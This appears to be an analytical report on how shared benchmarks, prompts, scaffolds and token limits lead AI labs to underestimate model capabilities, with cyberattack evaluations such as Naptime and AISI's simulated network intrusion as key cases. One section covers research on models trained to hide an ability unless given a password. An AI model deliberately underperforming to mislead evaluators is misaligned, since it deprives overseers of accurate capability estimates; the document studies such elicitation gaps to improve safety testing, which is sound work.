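Earlier models may already have been good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview after other AI tools had already searched the code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If these accounts are right, part of the apparent jump in April was an older ability that no benchmark had measured well. The labs may then have all underestimated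 it, but the evidence is weak. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and the labs may have known about the ability without publishing anything.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison also listed no test, for any of the four labs, of whether a model could help someone with the practical work of making a chemical weapon. Anthropic had not tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk. The tests listed for OpenAI were biological, although the company treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry together and applied the matching safeguards. Google DeepMind and xAI relied on WMDP's chemistry questions, which test only knowledge. Google DeepMind also had experts ask its model open-ended questions, but these covered biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

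A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that developers report for a new model. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, so it may mostly measure reasoning. Bias is a tendency rather than an ability, but the same thing could happen with a capability test. If several labs adopt a benchmark because of its name, they may all believe they have tested an ability when none of them has.

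Some gaps differ between labs. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers harmful manipulation, for instance, while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Finding an ability without a benchmark

Labs can sometimes find abilities that their benchmarks don't measure, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company tried it on real software. With little human help, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases wrote working attacks that used them. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to a small group of partners for defensive work.

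Anthropic also turned some of this work into a repeatable test. It had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox 147, but the model wrote working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. The new test gave a model 50 groups of crashes from that browser and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all of its successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6.

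Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored higher in the second run, without the two most useful bugs. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised the two bugs as promising. Presumably it then spent its attempts on them but couldn't finish an attack. So a fairly realistic test can understate ability too, if a model spends its attempts on an approach that it can't complete. The test could also overstate the danger, because it left out the sandbox and other defences that protect a real browser.

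This is only a partial counterexample because the discovery came from one lab's own investigation. The 100% score on Cybench was a warning sign, but another lab could not have inferred from such a score that its own model would find unknown flaws in a major browser. Testing on real software also requires security experts and, for closed software, the owner's permission, which not every developer will have. And if earlier models could already find many such flaws, the investigation came late.

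OpenAI also detected a major cyber ability before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then released Astra with stronger protections, as its first model at that level.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their everyday work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Everyday use can also lead staff to overestimate a model. In the first weeks, some reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, but these turned out to be smaller than they had seemed, or more dependent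 on human direction.

Weak benchmarks are probably easiest to work around in cybersecurity, because real software is easy to obtain and a tester can check within hours whether an attack works. Testers can't do this in biology, so developers have to keep using stand-ins for the real tasks. Biology is also where the four labs' tests overlap most. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for its previous models.

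## How prompts and scaffolds hide or reveal an ability

A good benchmark can still give a score that is much too low, because the score also depends on the prompt and the scaffold. Labs and outside evaluators often copy prompts and scaffolds from each other, or use the same ones for every model they test. If a shared prompt or scaffold leaves out something useful, it can lower the scores of several labs' models at once.

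### What each layer adds

The easiest improvement is to let the model reason before it answers. A language model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far, so the model can build on its reasoning steps only if it writes them out before answering.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that customers were already using. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. But on one test of common sense, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

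Worked examples in the prompt can also help, but how much depends heavily on what they contain. Eight examples with only questions and answers raised the same model's MultiArith score to 33.8%, while eight that also spelled out the reasoning raised it to 93.0%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had introduced examples of this second kind a few months earlier in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and they tested whether something other than the reasoning explained the gain. Models that wrote a row of dots before the answer, or wrote their reasoning after it, did about as well as with ordinary examples. The written steps therefore seem to matter, and not just the extra computing.

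These layers add up. The scores below are all for one Google model, PaLM 540B, on GSM8K.

| What the model does | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Reasons step by step | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Reasons several times, and the most common answer counts | 70.1% | 74.4% |

Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step examples helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and made some smaller models perform worse. A lab that tried the technique on a small model to save money could have concluded that it didn't work.

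Step-by-step reasoning comes close to being an ability that two labs both missed, since prompting for it improved OpenAI's and Google's models without retraining. But Wei and colleagues, who reported the effect, worked at Google, so Google knew about it by January 2022. Only models released before then could count as a shared miss, and outsiders don't know what their developers had tried.

Tools help in a different way. A model that is bad at long multiplication can write a short program to do it, and a model looking for a software flaw can run the software and see whether it crashes. Tools also let a model find and correct its own mistakes.

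A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long cyberattack fills it with commands, outputs and failed attempts. Some scaffolds then cut off the oldest text, so the model may lose a password it found earlier or repeat an attack that already failed. Compaction avoids this by shortening the history while keeping what the task still needs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction, and concludes that a scaffold without it would understate what some models can do. The result covers one model on one developer's tests, so leaving out compaction may affect other labs' models more or less.

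Retries can make a large difference even when nothing else changes. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.9^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy when success means crashing a program and much harder when the output is a laboratory protocol that nobody has tried. A majority vote doesn't need this check, but it works only if the right answer is also the most common one.

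AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind's score on its only safety test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts per task, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily, but later reported results from single attempts.

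### Putting the gains in terms of training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since ten extra points may be easy to get on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and some technique then raises its score. If a model without the technique would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, then:

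compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

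Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Estimates for individual tests ranged much more widely, from about 5 for training on carefully cleaned scientific text to more than 3,900 for training a model to follow instructions. Instruction training brought no gain on many other language tests, so the largest figures are weak evidence of a model's general ability.

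Fine-tuning a model to use these techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, although some techniques multiplied the compute needed for each answer by 100 or 200. Many people outside the labs could therefore improve a released model's performance as much as a far larger training run would.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and their figures describe the models of 2023. Larger models often benefit more from a technique than smaller ones, so a gain measured on one model may not carry over to the next. Developers have since trained many models to reason before answering, which makes the exact wording of a prompt less important. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and chance could explain the difference.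 Scaffolds still mattered on SWE-bench Verified, where switching them changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### GPT-4o and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, showed how much a better setup could improve a model's performance on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that the model had seemed to be failing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people, and their creator, François Chollet, designed them so that memorised knowledge would not help.

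*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all given the same direct prompt. GPT-4o solved 9% of the public puzzles and 5% of a second, unpublished set.

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) asked GPT-4o to write programs that carry out each puzzle's transformation instead of drawing the final grid. GPT-4o was very bad at reading grids from images, so Greenblatt also described them in text and added handwritten examples of careful reasoning to the prompt. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran each program on the example pairs, where the right answer was known, and picked the 12 most promising. It then showed GPT-4o what those programs had produced and asked for about 3,000 corrections. The software chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that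 got every example right.

With this method, GPT-4o solved 50% of 100 public puzzles. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 9%, because it covers only a sample and allowed three guesses per puzzle, although two guesses gave almost the same result. Chollet and colleagues report that a run of the method scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the unpublished ones. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, the 43% run used 2,048 programs per puzzle. The best estimates of the improvement are therefore from 9% to 42% on the public puzzles and from 5% to 43% on the unpublished ones.

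Greenblatt also measured how much the different parts contributed. The first prompt solved 25% of the puzzles with 1,024 programs each, and the best prompt solved 30%. Pooling the programs from all the prompts raised this to 37%, and adding the corrections raised it to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that without corrections, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Buying more attempts would therefore have cost an evaluator far more than showing the model its mistakes.

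Greenblatt argues that trying thousands of guesses doesn't explain how the puzzles were solved, because a few thousand random programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have been working out something close to the rule. This seems right, but GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell which of its programs were correct, so the 42% is a score for the model and the software together.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have had the same ability. It solved 21% of the public puzzles with the direct prompt. Jeremy Berman read Greenblatt's post, built a related method around Sonnet, and reached 58.5%. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he wondered whether frontier models already had the intelligence to solve the puzzles and only needed enough prodding. The 21% and 58.5% scores may come from different versions of the model, because Anthropic released an updated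 Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

If the versions were similar enough, the same plain prompt hid an ability in two labs' models. It is less clear that the developers missed it. None had reported it, but they had little reason to spend days on harmless puzzles before a release.

### How one prompt hid hacking ability in two labs' models

In early 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some of the tests, a model was given the full source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to reply with only the input, with no reasoning, and it couldn't run the program. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

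Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because no human expert works that way. In a project called Naptime, they gave models room to reason, a tool for reading the code, a Python interpreter and a debugger that shows what a program is doing as it runs. Their system automatically checked whether each attack had worked and started several fresh attempts. They also reran Meta's original prompt, which lets readers separate the effect of retries from that of the tools.

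These are the average scores on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which a model has to write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside room for. A full solution scores 1 and a partial one scores less.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
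| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

When GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt in both cases, its score rose from 2% to 71%. People often describe this result as a rise from 5% to 100%, but the 5% is Meta's published score for a single attempt, and the 100% allowed at least ten. Retries alone raised the score much less, and all the successes they added under Meta's prompt were partial solutions.

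The smaller models gained little from Naptime, partly because they had trouble using several tools in a row. The prompt also left out that they needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added this in one sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The tools helped much less on a second group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program. Glazunov and Brand had improved the crash detection for these tests and removed an unintended shortcut. With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 without Naptime and 0.32 with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.27 to 0.22 with it. With 20 attempts, both models scored 0.32 without Naptime, and they reached 0.55 and 0.58 with it. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt could have concluded that the tools made little difference.

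Naptime is strong evidence that one prompt can hide the same ability in models from two labs, since the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both rose from almost nothing to almost full marks. It is weaker evidence that both labs underestimated the ability before releasing their models. Meta published the tests after GPT-4 Turbo came out, so they can't have influenced OpenAI's decision to release it, and OpenAI and Google may have known more from their own tests.

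Glazunov and Brand called the newly visible ability "rather basic" because the test programs were small and always contained a flaw. But it was useful outside the benchmark. A successor to Naptime, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty version was released (Willison, 2024).

### One scaffold for every model

Evaluators often run every model in the same scaffold, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the scaffold and not the model. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, built a standard scaffold for this test, called CORE-Agent, and ran models from several companies in it.

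In December 2025 the leaderboard's team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78% by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as the scaffold. The team checked the result and found errors in its own grading of nine tasks. Fixing these raised the score to 95%.

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
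|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, when tested in the standard scaffold, but it scored almost twice as high in Claude Code. A lab that relied on the standard scaffold to show that its new model was no more capable than its last one would have been badly wrong.

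The team wasn't sure why the scores changed so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, then as several labs' models improve, a scaffold that once gave accurate results could become too restrictive for all of them at about the same time.

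CORE-Bench doesn't show that several labs underestimated the same ability. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the best scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 are 40% and 27%, but the page has no scores for either model in its own company's coding product. These models may have had a large hidden ability too, or none. The scores also came from an academic leaderboard, and Anthropic may well have known before release what Opus 4.5 could do in Claude Code.

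Specialised scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex seemed to beat METR's default scaffolds for the two models it compared, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Opus 4.5 apparently gained nothing from Claude Code on METR's tasks, although it gained 36 points from it on CORE-Bench. The finding conflicts with a critical essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which argues that METR's time horizons miss real progress because its scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex.

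A 2024 experiment by METR suggests a reason. METR spent considerable effort improving a basic scaffold for GPT-4, adding better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose only from 30% to 38%, which could have been chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. Building a scaffold that holds a model back seems much easier than improving one that already works. Most of the very large gains, including Naptime's, probably come from replacing a bad setup.

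If two organisations test a model with different scaffolds, a large difference in their scores shows that at least one setup has a problem. AI Lab Watch found an example in RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. On one part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said that the two organisations' scores weren't directly comparable, so the difference may not all come from the scaffold. If METR had used Anthropic's setup, outsiders would have had no reason to question Anthropic's scores.

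The interface through which a scaffold sends text to the model can also be a shared weakness, though few people think about it. Most AI companies accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can test nearly everyone's models with one program. Epoch AI notes that this can keep models from performing at their best. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common one on another agent benchmark.

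OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once. This should prevent the worst cases, in which an evaluator uses a much weaker setup than ordinary customers have. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible common scaffold for comparing different companies' models, since building the best scaffold for each model and task is impractical. Using a common scaffold would make the comparison fairer in one sense, but another lab's model may work less well in a scaffold that OpenAI designed around its own. And if evaluators run the models only in Codex, anything Codex leaves out will be missing from all their results.

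### Scaffolds built by stronger models

Building a good scaffold used to take an expert days. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked AI models to write scaffolds for a fairly weak model, GPT-5.4-mini. The models writing the scaffolds were stronger than GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each stronger model saw 195 questions with their answers, and the researchers then tested its scaffold on the full set of 3,900.

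GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to 0.76 on average and 0.91 at best. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 with a plain prompt, so a good scaffold raised the score more than using a larger model did.

Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. The answers in one of the four question sets depend mainly on whether a character saw something change, and some builders wrote rules that answered every question in that set correctly. In those cases the scaffold supplied an ability rather than revealing one that GPT-5.4-mini already had. This may not matter for a threshold decision, since someone who wants to misuse a model can use the same code. But it does matter for measuring an elicitation gap, because part of the difference between 0.49 and 0.91 comes from the builder's code.

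Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88, while those built by a Grok model averaged 0.56. If several evaluators used different builders, their results would vary widely, and they could tell from the highest score that the others were too low. If they all used the same weak builder, they would all get about 0.56 and have no higher score to reveal the underestimate.

A stronger target model had less room to improve, and its score sometimes fell. The overall score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.76 to 0.87, but its average fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on one set of questions that it already handled fairly well. Evaluators should therefore keep the plain setup as a comparison rather than assume that the more elaborate one reveals more ability.

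### When the hidden ability is known

In all these cases, a new setup brought out more ability than the old one, but nobody knew the model's full ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) deliberately hid an ability by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew how well each model did with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability a technique recovered without it.

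Researchers hid an ability in some models with ordinary password training and in others with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing and makes the ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes the signals inside a model while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models.

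Labs that relied on prompts alone would all have missed the coding ability, however different their prompts were. Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model because they lack access to its weights or to a service for training it. But the researchers hid these abilities deliberately, and an ability that a model has only lacked the right tools to use may be much easier to bring out.

### Which misses a lab could have avoided

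A lab can't use a technique that nobody has invented. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, step-by-step prompting was not an established method, and even in early 2022 researchers thought it needed carefully written examples. Kojima and colleagues point out that earlier work on these reasoning tasks hadn't reported scores without examples. The whole field shared the mistaken belief that models needed them, much as Knight and Leveson's students had misunderstood the same parts of their specification.

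The error in Meta's 2024 prompt, by contrast, was avoidable. Wei and colleagues had shown two years earlier that models do better when they can write out their reasoning, and other researchers had already given models tools and let them correct their mistakes. Meta's test allowed none of this. Glazunov and Brand cite this earlier work as the basis for Naptime.

Greenblatt's result falls in between. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode had already shown that a model can solve programming problems by writing huge numbers of programs and filtering them, and Greenblatt says the ARC-AGI method is similar in spirit. But getting it to work on ARC-AGI took six days, and no lab can spend six days on every benchmark for every model. A reasonable standard is whether a capable and motivated user could find the better setup soon after release. By that standard, labs should at least try the scaffolds their customers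 use, and they can try many more now that models can build scaffolds for other models.

The distinction also helps to show when sharing causes labs to miss abilities. If nobody has invented a technique, every lab will miss the abilities that depend on it, whether or not the labs share anything. If the technique exists and labs build their own scaffolds, at least one will probably include it, but every lab that relies on a shared scaffold without the technique will miss the same abilities.

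## How limits on computing lower every model's score

Even in a good scaffold, a model can fail a test because the evaluator stopped it too early. Nearly every test of an agent limits its tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), turns, running time or cost. These limits are probably the best-measured example of a shared setting that lowers scores, because researchers have run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same scaffold and recorded how their scores change with the limits.

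### Why evaluators set limits

Limits keep tests affordable and make results easier to compare. A stuck agent may run for a very long time, and every step costs money because the model rereads much of its history before acting. Token budgets often count this rereading, so an agent can use up millions of tokens while writing fairly little.

Until late 2025, a higher limit rarely changed the result. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so raising the limit mostly led to more failed steps. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by the blogger joelbkr, gives the example of PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. joelbkr thinks the agents' shorter time limit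 was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours.

A limit can therefore become too low without anyone changing it. The limit is often part of the benchmark, so one that is too low can affect several labs at once. On the leaderboard for TerminalBench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, each task has a time limit that entrants may not change. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Epoch AI gave both OpenAI's and xAI's models 100,000 tokens per problem before raising the limit tenfold in 2025.

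It's hard to tell how often labs use the same limits in their own tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 sources, including system cards and leaderboards, that reported results on five benchmarks, and found that 69% gave no token budget. The experiments below can therefore show that a shared limit lowers two labs' scores, but not that it misled either lab before a release.

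### Hacking tasks that take more than 10 million tokens

The first strong evidence came in March 2026 from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models dated from November 2025 and earlier. Both organisations used compaction or a similar technique.

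Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as the usual ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. If AISI used about as many tasks as the 71 in its later research, that is roughly six tasks that would have looked impossible under a 10-million-token limit.

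The long attempts were cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Irregular's average cost was under $1 for easier tasks and up to $20 for most harder ones, though a few tasks came close to $100. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A frontier lab can afford that for one set of tests, but the total grows quickly with more tasks, models and repeats.

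AISI acknowledges that the study covered only hacking, had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### How a limit can change a threshold decision

In AISI's results, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To illustrate what this could mean for safety decisions, AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Combining these figures with the logarithmic rule gives an estimate for every budget in between.

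Going from 2 to 50 million tokens takes log₂(25), or about 4.64, doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. With a budget of B million tokens:

success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(B / 2)

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards when a model succeeds 20% of the time, and the model scores 5% with 2 million tokens. Gaining the other 15 points takes about 2.8 doublings of the token budget, so the model would reach the threshold at about 14 million tokens.

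| Token budget | Estimated success rate | Result with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Below |
| 5 million | 12% | Below |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Below |
| 14 million | 20% | Roughly at the threshold |
| 20 million | 23% | Above |
| 50 million | 30% | Above |

If two labs had equally capable models and both stopped at 10 million tokens, each would record about 17.5% and conclude that it didn't need the safeguards.

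But both labs would have had a clue, because their models' success rate would have risen from 12% to 17.5% as the budget went from 5 to 10 million. One more doubling would probably take it past 20%. This kind of projection gets riskier the further it goes, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and the model may be unable to do the remaining tasks.

Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the token budget is tiny, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. AISI suggests that testing at the budget where the cost per success is lowest can get the most out of a model without overspending.

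That budget may be much too small for a safety test. In the example, if every attempt uses its full budget, one success takes about 40 million tokens with a limit of 2 million, 37 million with a limit of 3 million and 167 million with a limit of 50 million. Of these, the 3 million limit uses the fewest tokens per success, though the model succeeds only about 8% of the time. An attacker who wants to use as few tokens as possible per break-in might choose that limit, but a lab that used it for its threshold decision would badly underestimate the model.

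### From single scores to curves

AISI then tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. *More compute, more capability* reports the results, and McFadyen and colleagues describe the methods in detail. The main experiment tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks, all in the same simple scaffold with compaction. The researchers also reused AISI's data from two sets of hacking tests.

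AISI recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. Evaluators can then use one long test to calculate the score at any lower token limit. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed within 10 million tokens and another 15 succeed later, a 10-million-token limit would have given a score of 40% instead of 55%. AISI calls the plot of scores against token limits a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

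On the hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The models came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so any lower limit would have reduced both companies' scores. This is the clearest evidence that a token limit can lead different labs to underestimate the same ability.

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. Larger budgets barely raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

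The 25% figure overstates what many software evaluations miss, since some already allow far more than 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budgets that published evaluations typically allow and measured how much models gained beyond them. When the typical budgets covered a range, they measured gains from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the typical budget |
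|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but uncertain. Each has a margin of error of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

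Besides having larger budgets, models could submit many answers to the same task. In half of the attempts, they were told whether each answer was correct. The curves count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. This scoring is fairer for hacking than for medical advice, where it is hard to tell which answer is best. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

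On HealthBench, longer attempts barely helped, but letting models submit several answers and counting only the best one raised performance by about 14 points, with most of the gain coming within the first three answers. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little when the model gets weak feedback or none.

### Evidence that software is different

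AISI had already noted in March that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. METR generally spends enough on its time-horizon tests for a model's score to level off, so a higher limit would add little. METR (2026) depicts agents' scores as levelling off sooner than people's as spending rises, and considers this accurate for most tasks today, though it could change.

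The SWE-Bench Pro results fit METR's view. Nearly doubling the token budget, from 16 to 30 million, raised the score by only 0.3 points, equivalent to about 1 point for a tenfold increase. More than 90% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model had begun repeating itself, so few had run out of tokens.

TerminalBench fits it less well than the table suggests. The 1.3-point gain came from raising the token budget by only about a third, from 7.3 to 10 million. If scores rise with the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and more than a third of the unsolved attempts had used their entire budget.

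Some software projects need far more tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Whether a limit matters therefore seems to depend more on how long the task is and whether the model can check its progress than on whether the task involves software.

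*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose agents stop improving after a certain amount of computing, which varied between models and subjects. Beyond that point, more computing often makes them unstable and lowers their performance.

### Why limits stop the longest tasks first

Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, models used more tokens on tasks that take people longer. This held even when counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token limit is therefore most likely to cut off attempts at the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

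"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence to steal data from a protected database. No model finished it using fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, did on this attack and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the company attack with 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain would take that to about 15.6. Using the larger budget required no extra technical skill from the person running the model.

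In later data from "The Last Ones", two of five models levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. The other three were still improving. A low score that has levelled off is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, at least in that scaffold, but a low score that is still rising is much weaker evidence.

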